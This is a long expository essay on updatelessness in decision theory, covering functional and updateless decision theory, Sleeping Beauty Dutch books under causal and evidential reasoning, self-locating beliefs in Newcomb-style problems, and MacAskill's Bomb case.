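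An updateless theory could have kept the name UDT, but the reasons Bensinger and Soares gave for using the name FDT don't involve any disagreement about updating. Bensinger said that the name UDT seemed less likely to catch on and had come to refer to many different theories. He had also heard someone describe UDT as FDT plus a theory of anthropics (reasoning about one's own place in the world), so a separate name made it possible to assess FDT alone. Soares cited Dai's doubts about causal graphs, which he recalled as one reason Dai declined to be a co-author.

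### Forgetting only what depends on the choice

*Operationalizing FDT*, a 2026 forum post, describes a way to build some of the benefits of updatelessness into the intervention without giving up updating in general.

In an ordinary causal problem, an agent can't observe the effects of her act before she acts, so it doesn't matter whether an intervention would erase her knowledge of them. In a logical graph, it can matter. Whether the hitchhiker reaches the city depends, through the driver's prediction, on whether her algorithm pays, and she already knows that she has reached it. Anyone who defines a logical intervention has to decide whether she keeps this knowledge and whether to cut the links into her choice, as Pearl's interventions do, which gives four options.

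| | Keep known facts downstream of the choice | Forget them |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the links into the choice | Option 1 | Option 2 |
| Leave those links in place | Option 3 (EDT) | Option 4 |

In the post's version of Parfit's hitchhiker, rescue is worth 1,000 and paying costs 1. Under option 1, the traveller still knows she is in the city, so she compares 999 for paying with 1,000 for refusing, and refuses. Under option 2, she forgets that she has arrived and then sets "my algorithm pays" to yes or no. She chooses yes, because the driver then rescues her and she ends up with 999, whereas if she chose no, the driver would leave her behind and she would get nothing. She also pays under option 4.

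The traveller discards only her knowledge that she has arrived, and she has to discard it because her arrival depends on her choice. She keeps everything else she has learned, so she needs neither a general rule against updating nor an earlier promise.

Options 2 and 4 differ in a variant of XOR blackmail. Early in life, an agent finds a proof that either she will die soon or she will burn $10, but not both. Burning the money does not influence whether she dies. According to the post, she burns it under option 4 but not under option 2, probably because option 4 keeps correlations that run through facts upstream of her choice, while option 2 cuts them. The post endorses neither answer and expresses doubt that an agent who never updates on messages could come across such a proof.

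Forgetting downstream facts doesn't make the agent pay in counterfactual mugging. How the coin landed doesn't depend on her choice, so she still knows that it landed tails, and she refuses. The post's full procedure also includes a separate rule never to update on observations, which is meant to stop the agent from counting evidence about her own location twice. With that rule, she would pay after an ordinary coin toss.

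Even under the full recipe, she doesn't pay when Omega uses a digit of pi. The digit doesn't depend on her choice, so the intervention leaves it unchanged. If she calculated the digit herself, it isn't an observation, so the rule against updating doesn't apply. To pay, she would need a further commitment to act as she would have wanted before doing the calculation. The post treats this commitment as an optional addition to FDT.

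All this assumes the agent can tell which logical facts are downstream of her choice. The post suggests inferring this from conditional independence among the facts, as researchers do with ordinary causes. But an agent who already knows the facts gives them probabilities close to 1, which leaves no correlations to examine. She would have to go back to a time when she was still unsure, for example to an earlier stage of a logical inductor. So even this limited kind of forgetting may require her to consult credences she no longer holds.

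The post instead proposes counting two facts as dependent if their shortest proofs share parts, or, more generally, if the informal arguments for them do. That would work even for facts the agent already knows. A commenter objects that it would miss negative dependence, where one fact makes another less likely, because having a proof of one claim never makes another claim harder to prove.

Comparing this approach with the published equation shows how much the case for calling FDT updateless depends on that equation. The middle column of the table below uses option 2 without the extra rule against updating.

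| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Published equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parfit's hitchhiker | keep money | pay | pay |
| Transparent Newcomb | two boxes | one box | one box |
| Mechanical blackmail | pay | refuse | refuse |
| Counterfactual mugging | refuse | refuse | pay |

In the first three problems, what the agent observes depends on a prediction of her choice, so she forgets it under option 2. Option 2 and the published equation give different verdicts only in counterfactual mugging, the one problem of the four that Yudkowsky and Soares don't discuss. A theory in which the agent keeps every observation except those that depend on her choice could therefore give all the verdicts in their paper.

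Those verdicts alone can't show that FDT is updateless in general, but its equation and Yudkowsky and Soares's explanation of it do. The equation doesn't condition on the agent's observations, and they explain that this is deliberate, because an FDT agent responds to evidence by changing where she intervenes. Bensinger's testimony and MIRI's announcement also support this reading. On this evidence, the published theory is updateless about whatever the agent observes within a decision problem. The theory as defined by the equation is the counterpart of UDT 1.0, and only the version in the footnotes matches UDT 1.1.

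## Which beliefs about one's own location fit causal and evidential decision theory?

An updateful agent judges her options by what she believes now. But she may not know how many times she faces the same choice, or which of those times this is, and then it is unclear what she should believe. Self-locating beliefs are beliefs about who, where or when one is. Philosophers disagree about how to update them, and which update rule leads to good bets depends on whether the agent follows CDT or EDT.

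### Sleeping Beauty

In Adam Elga's 2000 version of the Sleeping Beauty problem, researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, and she doesn't remember Monday's waking. She knows all this in advance. When she wakes, without knowing what day it is, what should her credence in heads be?

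Halfers answer one half because Beauty knew she would wake at least once however the coin landed, so she learns nothing about the coin by waking. Thirders answer one third because, if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, only about a third of her wakings would follow heads.

Thirding follows from the self-indication assumption (SIA), under which an agent gives more credence to a possible world the more observers it contains who could be her, given what she knows. The tails world contains two such wakings and the heads world one, so tails gets twice the credence of heads. Halfing follows from one version of the self-sampling assumption (SSA), under which an agent reasons as if she were a random member of some reference class of observers in the actual world. A world loses credence only to the extent that members of the reference class in that world have different evidence from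 hers. If the class contains only Beauty's wakings, they all have the same evidence, so heads keeps its credence of one half.

Halfers also disagree about how probable Beauty should consider heads if she learns that it is Monday. David Lewis assigned probability 1/2 to heads and 1/4 to each of the two tails wakings, so ruling out Tuesday raises the probability of heads to 2/3. "Double halfers" keep it at 1/2, which is also the probability thirders assign after learning that it is Monday.

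Philosophers still disagree about what Beauty's credence in heads should be. In *Bayesian Beauty*, Milano argues that thirding satisfies the standard Bayesian principles, although many philosophers think the problem challenges those principles. In *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, Ackermans (2026) supposes that Beauty dreams before she wakes. She gives heads a credence of one half while dreaming, but should lower it when she learns that someone has woken her today. This argument uses only principles that Lewis's followers accept. With two further assumptions about her credences while dreaming, it implies that her new credence should be one third.

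### The odds each pairing accepts

Suppose that every time Beauty wakes, she can accept a bet that wins her $1 if the coin landed tails and loses her $L if it landed heads. On Sunday, the expected value of a policy of accepting is 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $L, because she wins twice after tails. This is positive when L is less than 2.

A CDT agent who has woken holds fixed what she does at any other waking, so she counts only the present bet. An EDT agent treats accepting now as evidence that she also accepts at the other waking, so she counts two bets if the coin landed tails.

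| | Credence in tails | Bets counted after tails | Most she will risk to win $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy chosen on Sunday | 1/2 | 2 | $2 |
| CDT with thirding | 2/3 | 1 | $2 |
| EDT with halfing | 1/2 | 2 | $2 |
| EDT with thirding | 2/3 | 2 | $4 |
| CDT with halfing | 1/2 | 1 | $1 |

CDT with thirding and EDT with halfing both give the same 2:1 odds as the Sunday policy. The causal thirder counts the extra tails waking in her credence, while the evidential halfer counts it when calculating what she would win by accepting the bet.

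An evidential thirder counts the extra waking in both her credence and her payoff, so she accepts odds of up to 4:1. For example, she will risk $3 to win $1 because she expects to gain 2/3 × $2 − 1/3 × $3 = $0.33, even though the same policy had an expected loss of $0.50 on Sunday. A causal halfer counts the extra waking in neither. She refuses to risk $1.50 to win $1, although a policy of accepting had an expected gain of $0.25 on Sunday.

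The odds change if the bookie pays differently, but the same two pairings still match the Sunday policy. Suppose that after tails he settles only Tuesday's bet. The Sunday policy is then to accept only if L is less than 1. A causal thirder follows the same rule, because she gives one third to each waking and knows that Monday's bet after tails is void. An evidential halfer does too, because she now counts one win after tails. An evidential thirder will risk up to $2, and a causal halfer will risk no more than $0.50.

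### Bets that are sure to lose

A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one, although together they guarantee her a loss. It is harder to dismiss than an argument from Beauty's Sunday policy, because a critic could deny that she should still care about that policy. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer 2015) describes a Dutch book that Christopher Hitchcock devised against halfers in 2004.

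| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday: $15 for a ticket that pays $30 on tails | −$15 | +$15 |
| Each waking: $10 for a ticket that pays $20 on heads | +$10 | −$10, twice |
| Total | −$5 | −$5 |

A causal halfer considers both tickets fair and would want them if they were a few cents more favorable. An evidential halfer refuses the second ticket because she expects to lose $5 (0.5 × $10 − 0.5 × $20 = −$5). Arntzenius anticipated this difference in 2002.

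After tails, Monday's Beauty and Tuesday's Beauty are in much the same position as the twins in the prisoner's dilemma. *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* restates a Dutch book of this kind as a game between two clones. In this game, CDT agents expect to lose $10 and EDT agents break even.

Rachael Briggs constructed a Dutch book against evidential thirders. On Sunday, Beauty takes a bet that wins $15 on heads and loses $15 on tails. At each waking, she takes another that loses $20 on heads and wins $5 on tails. She loses $5 in total either way. By her calculation, the waking bet is worth 2/3 × $10 − 1/3 × $20 = $0, so she would again accept it for a few extra cents.

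Lewis's halfers can be led into a sure loss whichever decision theory they follow. Suppose that Beauty buys Hitchcock's Sunday ticket, and that on Monday the bookie tells her the day and offers a ticket that costs $20 and pays $30 on heads. Her credence in heads is then 2/3, so she thinks the price is fair. If the coin landed heads, she loses $15 on the first ticket and gains $10 on the second. If it landed tails, she gains $15 on the first and loses $20 on the second. Either way she loses $5. She makes only one bet after waking, so it doesn't matter whether she reasons causally or evidentially. In 2008, Kai Draper and Joel Pust published a Dutch book of this kind, which doesn't work against double halfers.

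The bookie must not exploit information that Beauty lacks. For example, he could sell a causal thirder a Sunday ticket that costs $15 and pays $30 on heads, then a Monday ticket that costs $20 and pays $30 on tails. She would lose $5 however the coin landed, but only if she didn't know that he makes the second offer only on Mondays. If she knew, she could infer from the offer that it was Monday, her credence in tails would fall to one half, and she would refuse. Hitchcock's bookie has no such advantage, because he can sleep and wake on the same schedule as Beauty, with the same memory loss, and offer the same ticket every time.

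According to Conitzer, Briggs proved in 2010 that causal thirders and evidential halfers are immune to fair Dutch books in Sleeping Beauty and a range of variants. Both accept a bet exactly when

Σ Cr(W) × N(W) × X(W) > 0

Here Cr(W) is a halfer's credence in world W, N(W) is the number of wakings in W, and X(W) is what a single bet pays there. An evidential halfer uses N(W) as the number of bets she expects to make in W, while a causal thirder already includes it as a factor in her credence in W. The proof assumes that Beauty has the same information at every waking and is certain to bet the same way each time. It also assumes that accepting a bet is no evidence about the coin and has no effects besides the payoff.

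*Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends halfing by arguing that CDT is unsuitable for this problem, so Hitchcock's Dutch book does not count against halfing. This is consistent with Briggs's proof, but it leaves halfers dependent on EDT, which has its own problems when Beauty's wakings don't look alike.

### Rooms of different colors

Even irrelevant information can change a halfer's credence in heads. Suppose that Beauty sees a red sheet of paper on one day and a blue sheet on the other, in an order settled by a separate coin. Seeing red when she wakes rules out half of the heads possibilities but none of the tails ones, because after tails she sees red on one of the two days. On the standard halfer rule, her credence in heads drops to one third, and it would drop by the same amount if she saw blue. Briggs counted this against halfing.

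Conitzer noticed that a change of color also breaks the link between halfing and EDT. In his case, Beauty always wakes on both days. One coin toss decides whether Monday's room is white or black. Another decides whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite color to Monday's. On Sunday, a bookie offers her a ticket that costs $20 and pays $42 if Tuesday's room is grey. Each time she wakes in a white or black room, he offers her a ticket that costs $24 and pays $33 if Tuesday's room is not grey.

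| | White, then grey | White, then black | Black, then white | Black, then grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday ticket | +$22 | −$20 | −$20 | +$22 |
| Tickets in white and black rooms | −$24 | +$9, twice | +$9, twice | −$24 |
| Total | −$2 | −$2 | −$2 | −$2 |

Everyone should buy the Sunday ticket, which has an expected gain of $1. If Beauty then wakes in a white room, she can rule out "black, then grey". Each of the other three sequences contains exactly one white room, so halfers and thirders agree that each has a probability of one third. A CDT agent values the new ticket at 2/3 × $33 = $22 and refuses to pay $24 for it.

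An EDT agent reasons that if she buys the ticket in a white room, she would also buy it in a black one, since the bet is the same in both. She therefore expects to gain 2/3 × $18 − 1/3 × $24 = $4 and buys it. She does the same in a black room, so she is sure to lose $2 overall.

Her mistake is to count what she would do in black rooms after ruling out the only sequence in which buying there loses money. Conitzer suggests that a causal thirder would say an evidential halfer ordinarily makes two mistakes that cancel out: she counts the effect of her act too many times, and she gives too little credence to worlds with many wakings. In the colored rooms she has the right credences, so only the overcounting remains.

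An evidentialist could deny that her choice in a white room is evidence about her choice in a black one. Conitzer finds this unreasonable, because if we see Kim being kind to someone on her left, we also expect her to be kind to people on her right. He adds that a brain scan might have shown Beauty that color has no influence on her decisions, and that one such case is enough to count against EDT.

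The problem doesn't require memory loss either. Suppose two Beauties who reason alike share a bank account, and one wakes whenever the original Beauty would have seen white and the other whenever she would have seen black. They accept the same losing bets. Conitzer is more cautious about this case, since rational agents in a prisoner's dilemma can also do badly as a group. Unlike those agents, though, the two Beauties want the same thing.

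Updateless EDT avoids this Dutch book. Before the experiment, a policy of buying the ticket in white and black rooms has an expected value of 0.5 × $18 − 0.5 × $24 = −$3, so an updateless agent rejects that policy. The Dutch book therefore counts against combining evidential dependence with updating. Stuart Armstrong took a related approach in his anthropic decision theory, which extends solutions to the Sleeping Beauty problem to agents who are linked but not identical. He offers it as a way to secure certain gains, without claiming that it is the ideal decision theory.

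### The calculator bet

Paul Christiano describes a case in which an agent gives a mathematical statement X a probability of one half. She consults a calculator that is right 99% of the time, and it outputs "true". Nobody loses any memories, and the number of observers is the same whether or not X is true. At what odds should she bet on X?

She should presumably bet like someone who is 99% confident. But suppose she is offered a bet that wins $1 if X is true and loses $1,000 if it is false. The universe is so big that N copies of her face the same bet, and their calculators err independently. Suppose also that she cares about the copies' total winnings and treats her uncertainty about mathematics like any other uncertainty. If she updates on the calculator's answer and then applies EDT, she reasons as follows.

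- X is true with probability 0.99. In that case 0.99N copies see "true" and accept the bet with her, winning $0.99N in total.
- X is false with probability 0.01. In that case only 0.01N copies see "true" and accept, losing $10N in total.

The expected gain is 0.99 × $0.99N − 0.01 × $10N, or about $0.88N, so she accepts. She would risk up to $9,801 to win $1, as if she were 99.99% confident. Under her prior, the same policy has an expected value of 0.5 × $0.99N − 0.5 × $10N, a loss of about $4.5N.

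She has used the calculator's answer twice, once to raise her credence in X and again to work out how many copies are betting with her. The answer favors X by 99:1, so counting it twice gives 9,801:1. An evidential thirder does the same in Sleeping Beauty, where counting the 2:1 evidence for tails twice gives 4:1.

An EDT agent with these values has to count her copies, because their choices correlate with hers. Christiano concludes that she should not update. In his view, the usual arguments for updating are about how an agent should bet, and an EDT agent already bets correctly if she starts from her prior and adds up what happens wherever someone in her position makes the same choice. Updating describes the result of this calculation and should not also be an input to it. On this view, an evidentialist has to be updateless.

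The calculation shows somewhat less than this. If the agent cares only about her own winnings, she has no reason to add up her copies' winnings, and she bets at 99% even if she updates. Christiano is less sure that selfish agents should be updateless, and thinks cases like transparent Newcomb are partly a question of values or identity.

A weaker kind of update, evidential halfing, passes the calculator test. The agent rules out only the worlds in which nobody makes her observation and leaves the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. In a universe with many copies, some of them see "true" whether or not X is true, so she rules out nothing and bets at the right odds. But the weaker update fails in Conitzer's rooms, where ruling out "black, then grey" is enough to mislead her. An evidentialist who wants to avoid both mistakes, and who accepts that her choice is evidence about what she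 would do on seeing something else, has good reason to stop updating altogether.

### Does functional decision theory count twice?

An FDT agent also makes a single choice for every place where her decision function receives the same input. If she first updated as a thirder does, she would accept odds of 4:1 in Sleeping Beauty, as an evidential thirder does. But under the published equation she doesn't condition on having woken, so she assigns heads and tails a probability of one half each, counts two bets after tails, and accepts 2:1. She would accept the wrong odds only if her prior already contained the thirder's credence.

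In Conitzer's rooms, even an updateful FDT agent may avoid losing money. "White" and "black" are different inputs, so she can vary her output for one while holding the other fixed. Buying the ticket in a white room is then worth 2/3 × $9 − 1/3 × $24 = −$2, so she refuses. If her reasoning ignores color so completely that changing one output changes the other, she buys the ticket and loses money like an EDT agent. Determining which case applies requires the missing theory of logical dependence.

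If the agent forgets only what depends on her choice, she can still double count, because neither the coin nor the truth of X depends on that choice. The forum post that proposes such forgetting therefore also forbids updating on observations. It concedes that this boundary is arbitrary, since the agent may revise her beliefs if she works out X in her head but not if she reads the answer off a calculator.

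### When a causal agent can accept the best policy

CDT agents who third don't count their evidence twice, so they have no comparable reason to give up updating. In 1997, Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proved a general result about such agents. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, restate it for an agent who may face a decision several times without being able to tell the occasions apart. Her credence that she is at a particular decision point s is

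P(s) = expected number of times she is at s ÷ expected number of decisions in total

This is a general form of thirding. A policy is ex ante optimal if it has the highest expected utility before any observation. According to the theorem, every such policy is ratifiable for a CDT agent with these credences, which means that if she expects to follow it at every other decision point, she can't expect to gain by departing from it at the current one.

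Jessica Taylor's *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* (2016) proves a similar result for settings where an agent's act depends only on its current observation. "UDT policy" here means the policy judged best in advance.

The converse is false, as Taylor also showed. In one counterexample, an absent-minded driver is on a road with two identical exits and can't remember whether she has already passed one. Leaving at the first exit is worth 1, leaving at the second is worth 0, and driving past both is worth 2, so the best policy is to keep driving. But if she expects to leave whenever she sees an exit, she must be at the first one. If she drove past it, she would expect to leave at the second and get 0, so she leaves now and gets 1.

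"Always leave" is therefore ratifiable, even though it earns half as much as the best policy. In fact, so is the worst policy of all. If she drives on with probability p at each exit, her expected utility before setting out is

(1 − p) × 1 + p² × 2

which is lowest, at 0.875, when p is 1/4. If she expects to follow that policy, thirding gives her a credence of 4/5 that she is at the first exit. Leaving is then worth 0.8, and driving on is worth 4/5 × 0.5 + 1/5 × 2 = 0.8. She has no reason to change.

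This is because CDT with thirding tests only small changes. Oesterheld and Conitzer showed in 2022 that a policy is ratifiable in this sense exactly when no slight shift toward any act would raise its expected utility at first order. The best policy always passes this test, but so can a policy that is only better than its neighbors, or one at a local minimum of expected utility, where the slope is zero. The theorems prove that CDT is compatible with the best policy, but not that a CDT agent will choose it. An updateless agent compares whole policies, so it keeps driving.

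### Being inside the prediction

These theorems cover only dependence between exact copies. They can cover Newcomb's problem if the predictor simulates the agent to make the prediction. The agent then can't be sure that she isn't the simulation.

Suppose the agent assigns probability one half to being the simulation. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in box B. If she is the real agent, taking one box costs her $1,000. Under CDT, one-boxing is therefore better by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500. Her view of dependence is still causal. She thinks her act causes either the prediction or the final choice, but never both, whereas a follower of FDT thinks her decision determines both.

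The argument assumes that a simulated agent would care about the real agent's money. If she cared only about what happened to her inside the simulation, getting box B filled for the real agent would give her no reason to take only one box.

Cooper and colleagues then consider a predictor who is right only 75% of the time. In their model, she tosses a coin. On heads, she decides at random whether to fill box B. On tails, she simulates the agent and fills the box only if the simulation takes one box. Box B is therefore full 75% of the time for an agent who takes one box and 25% of the time for an agent who takes both. Before the game, the expected payoff is $750,000 for one-boxing and $251,000 for two-boxing.

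This has the structure of Sleeping Beauty, with one choice after heads and two after tails. A halfer gives tails one half and divides it between the two choices, so her credence in being simulated is 1/4. A thirder's is 1/3. The advantage of one-boxing under CDT is then

- halfing: 1/4 × $1,000,000 − 3/4 × $1,000 = $249,250;
- thirding: 1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $1,000 = about $332,667.

The halfer and the thirder both take one box, as would anyone whose credence in being simulated was above about 0.1%. But the halfer is right only because the visible prize is small. Suppose the transparent box held $400,000. One-boxing would still be the better policy before the game, with an expected payoff of $750,000 compared with $650,000 for two-boxing. The thirder would still take one box, for an expected gain of about $66,667 over taking both. The halfer would calculate that gain as 1/4 × $1,000,000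 − 3/4 × $400,000 = −$50,000 and take both boxes.

A predictor need not run anything that counts as a simulation. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps identify with anything that is certain to act as she does, since its behavior may be all that matters. This is the most doubtful step for a causal theorist, because giving real credence to being a line in somebody's notebook is much harder to accept than wondering whether one is a detailed simulation.

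### Dependence that is not copying

Often the other party is only similar to the agent. In another of Cooper and colleagues' examples, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma against her twin Theodora. Theodora will choose twice, and between the choices a sleeping drug will erase her memory. She counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea's payoffs are as follows.

| | Theodora cooperates twice | Theodora defects at least once |
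|---|---|---|
| Dorothea cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Dorothea defects | 5 | 2 |

Dorothea can randomize. She thinks that if she cooperates with probability p, Theodora will cooperate on each waking with probability

F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

So Theodora favors the same act as Dorothea, but less strongly. Dorothea can treat each of Theodora's choices as the result of three simulations of Dorothea. Theodora takes the act that most of them choose with probability 5/6 and the opposite act otherwise, which gives exactly this formula. Two wakings make six simulations, so a thirder in Dorothea's position assigns probability 6/7 to being one of them and 1/7 to being the real Dorothea.

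With these credences, three policies are ratifiable under CDT: always defecting, cooperating about 36% of the time, and cooperating about 88% of the time. Their expected utilities before the game are about 2.08, 1.68 and 2.19. The last is the best available, and the second is the worst. (The formula that Cooper and colleagues print for expected utility leaves out a square, since Theodora must cooperate twice, but the policies they report are correct.)

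A fixed number of simulations can reproduce F only if F is a polynomial that can be written with no negative coefficients. For example, no finite number of simulations could reproduce the behavior of someone who cooperates with probability 4p(1 − p). She never cooperates if the agent always defects, and always does if the agent tosses a fair coin. But even with a fair coin, every simulation might happen to defect, and the simulator couldn't distinguish this from an agent who always defects.

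For other cases, Cooper and colleagues prove two weaker results. If F is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps as the agent's policy changes, simulation models can approximate it arbitrarily closely, and some policies that CDT allows in those models approach an optimal one. If F is differentiable, meaning that it has a well-defined slope everywhere, the agent can use a model that is accurate only for small departures from the policy she expects to follow. Ratifiability under CDT depends only on such departures, so every ex ante optimal policy is ratifiable.

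They also give a method that doesn't use simulations, "generalised generalised thirding", in which the agent weights her credence in being each part of her environment by how strongly that part responds to her policy. In a second version of the twins' game, a drug may make Dorothea choose at random, and F contains a square root. Cooperating for certain is now the best policy. Cooperation is ratifiable both under one set of weights, which gives Dorothea a credence of 1/6 in being herself, and under a local simulation model, which gives her 1/3.

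This freedom is useful mathematically, but it makes the credences harder to take literally. If an agent can assign either 1/6 or 1/3 to being herself, with no evidence favoring one over the other, the number looks more like a device for getting CDT to recommend the right act than a belief about where she is. Cooper and colleagues say they are looking for beliefs that would justify good policies.

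Observations add a further difficulty. If the twins in a prisoner's dilemma wear shoes of different colors, each can see which twin she is. To cooperate under CDT, she may have to give some credence to being the twin with the other shoes. Conitzer's rooms raised a similar problem for EDT agents, because the agent could tell the correlated choices apart.

### Where no beliefs are enough

Cooper and colleagues prove that if F can be discontinuous, then in some problems the best policy is not ratifiable under any reasonable self-locating beliefs. They count such beliefs as reasonable only if the agent gives some credence to being an exact copy of herself whenever one exists, and none to being in a situation that never occurs under the policy she expects to follow.

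A Newcomb problem with two predictors shows how this can happen. Each predictor votes to fill box B if the agent is certain to take only that box, and votes to leave it empty if there is any chance that she will take both. The box stays empty only if both predictors vote to leave it empty. The best policy is to one-box for certain. Suppose that a CDT agent expects to follow this policy and considers taking both boxes just this once. If she is the real agent, she would gain $1,000. If she is either predictor's model of her, she would change only that predictor's vote, and the box would still be filled because the other predictor votes to fill it. She therefore expects to do better by taking both boxes, however she divides her credence among these possibilities.

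The same failure couldn't occur if the predictors' votes varied smoothly with her policy. A slight chance of two-boxing would then create only a very slight chance that both voted against her, so one-boxing for certain would no longer be the best policy.

Cooper and colleagues also assume that, once the policies are fixed, acts at different decision points are statistically independent. They show that their results fail without this assumption.

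### How independent are the two questions?

In MacDermott and colleagues' table, an updateful agent takes both boxes in transparent Newcomb. This assumes she is sure she is the real agent. If the predictor simulates her seeing a full box, a CDT agent who sees a full box can update on what she sees, give some credence to being in the simulation, and take one box for purely causal reasons. Taking one box therefore doesn't prove that an agent is updateless unless we also know what she believes about her location. In ordinary Newcomb, too, a CDT agent who thinks she might be in a simulation may take one box without adopting a new view of dependence or refusing to update.

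"Updateful" thus covers several positions, and which of them works best depends on whether the agent follows causal or evidential decision theory. A causal agent bets well if she updates by thirding. An impartial evidential agent bets worse the more thoroughly she updates, and in Conitzer's rooms example she bets badly even if she updates by halfing. Evidentialists therefore have a reason to become updateless that causal theorists don't share, and this reason doesn't depend on wanting to pay in counterfactual mugging.

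The questions are still distinct, since an agent could coherently follow any of the four pairings in Sleeping Beauty. Thirding also doesn't make an updateful causal agent equivalent to an updateless one. Both can keep driving past the exits, but if they start out expecting to leave, only the updateless agent has a reason to keep driving.

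## Should an agent keep choosing from a prior after it has learned more?

Evidentialists have their own reason to stop updating, since an EDT agent who updates can count the same evidence twice. Yudkowsky and Soares, discussing transparent Newcomb, give three arguments meant for everyone. They argue that an agent should act as she would have precommitted to act, that she should never expect information to make her worse off, and that agents who meet these standards get more of what they want. They offer these arguments in support of FDT, but none of them requires logical dependence, so an updateless EDT agent could give them too.

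### The argument from precommitment

If CDT and EDT agents knew they were about to face transparent Newcomb, both would bind themselves to take only the full box. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind yourself to an act, it should also be rational to act, predictably, as though you had. An agent who does this doesn't need the foresight, and sometimes the money, that binding requires.

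A CDT agent can accept this argument without changing her view of dependence. In Yudkowsky's 2010 thought experiment, someone offers her two binding commitments. One makes her take one box in Newcomb's problem and takes effect before the prediction. The other stops her from smoking in the smoking lesion problem and takes effect before the cancer spreads. She accepts the first because it causes the predictor to fill the box, and declines the second because it would not improve her health. She would also decline the first if it were offered after the prediction. So the argument can make her updateless only about predictions she can still influence.

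Even if an agent should bind herself in advance to leave the $1,000 behind, it is doubtful that she should leave it when she isn't bound. Binding herself changes what the predictor does, whereas leaving the $1,000 when she can already see the million only reduces her winnings. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, some causal theorists, including Burgess and Joyce, accept that rationality can be inconsistent over time in this way. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a theory is a poor candidate for the correct one if it advises agents to stop following it as soon as they can.

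Meacham examines this requirement more carefully, using Brian Skyrms's idea of a self-recommending theory, one that ranks its own followers' strategy among the best. A theory should not have to pass this test from every standpoint. An agent who knows that a coin landed heads and that she will forget this may rank "always bet on heads" above following EDT, but that is not a criticism of EDT. Meacham therefore sets aside agents who expect to forget, to change their desires or to break their own rules. EDT still fails the test in transparent Newcomb, where it ranks dedicated one-boxers above its own followers, and CDT fails it in the case of Eve and the apple.

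An updateless theory passes the test if the agent ranks strategies by her prior, because the theory recommends the strategy that ranks highest by that prior. But if she has seen the coin land tails and ranks strategies by her new credences, a strategy of refusing Omega ranks higher than the one she is following. The test supports updatelessness only if she should still rank strategies by her prior, which is what the two sides disagree about.

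### The argument from information

According to Yudkowsky and Soares, economists widely accept that a rational agent never expects to lose by learning something. EDT agents break this rule when they pay for a blindfold in transparent Newcomb. An updateful FDT agent, who holds fixed what she sees, would pay just as much, so replacing evidential with logical dependence doesn't remove the incentive to pay. The agent has to stop updating to remove it.

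A CDT agent gains nothing from the blindfold, because she takes both boxes either way, but she would pay to avoid other information. In mechanical blackmail, a victim who has her letters destroyed unopened can't give in to a demand, so an infallible blackmailer who knows this never starts the program. A CDT agent who expects to give in would pay up to $1,000 to have her letters destroyed, while an updateless agent can read hers safely.

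But that common claim holds only if looking changes nothing except what the agent knows. Here, other people react to how she would use the information. An updateful agent can therefore say that she objects only to what predictors do to people who have the information, not to the information itself. Having to avoid it is a real disadvantage that updateless agents don't face, but it doesn't show that her preferences are incoherent.

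### The argument from utility

Yudkowsky and Soares think the other two arguments get their force from this one. Agents who would take only the full box almost always see a full box, so they get rich. They add that a parent would be glad to hear that her daughter follows FDT, whichever decision theory the parent accepts, and that it would be strange to hide textbooks on the correct theory from loved ones for fear of convincing them. A daughter who followed updateless EDT would do equally well in transparent Newcomb, and so would one who followed updateless CDT, if she adopted her policy before the prediction.

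The parent hears the news before her daughter has met any predictor. If she heard instead that her daughter was looking at a full box, she would hope that her daughter took both boxes and got the extra $1,000. Comparing average winnings also assumes the earlier standpoint. The policy with the highest expected utility under an accurate prior will have the highest average across everyone who might face the problem. An updateful agent can accept this and still ask why she should care about the average once she knows which case is hers.

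### Bomb

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, by the philosopher Will MacAskill, tests this question with a hard case called Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and if she takes it she will burn slowly to death. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left if and only if the simulation took Right. Such predictions fail once in a trillion trillion times. The predictor left a note saying that the agent was expected to take Right. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face a predictor again, so she has no reputation to protect.

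CDT and EDT agents take Right. MacAskill objects that an FDT agent takes Left, knowing that it will kill her. Let D be the number of dollars she would pay to avoid this death. Before she looks, her two possible responses to seeing a bomb compare as follows.

| Response to a bomb in Left | Predictor right | Predictor wrong | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take Right | bomb, loses $100 | no bomb, loses nothing | about $100 |
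| Take Left | no bomb, loses nothing | bomb, dies | D ÷ 10²⁴ |

Taking Left is the better policy unless D, the amount she would give up to avoid the death, is more than $10²⁶. If D is $1 billion, the policy's expected cost is a quadrillionth of a dollar.

The table assumes that the predictor forecasts how the agent would respond to seeing a bomb. MacAskill doesn't say what the simulated agent saw. If she saw neither bomb nor note, the best policy is to take Left when there is no bomb and Right when there is one, so an updateless agent who sees the bomb takes Right, pays $100 and lives. Elias Schmied's July 2026 forum post, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”*, removes the ambiguity by stipulating that the predictor considered exactly this situation.

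With that repair, the objection applies to more than FDT. An updateless EDT agent also takes Left, because a policy of taking Left is evidence that the predictor left the bomb out. What an updateless CDT agent does depends on when her policy came to exist. If the predictor examined a policy that she already had, intervening on the policy changes the prediction, so she takes Left. If the predictor died before anything implemented her policy, the chance of a bomb is some fixed p. Taking Left then has an expected loss of p × D and taking Right has an expected loss of p × $100, so she takes Right. An updateful FDT agent also takes Right, because she treats the bomb's presence as fixed. Bomb is therefore an objection to choosing from a prior, and someone who believes in logical dependence can avoid it by updating.

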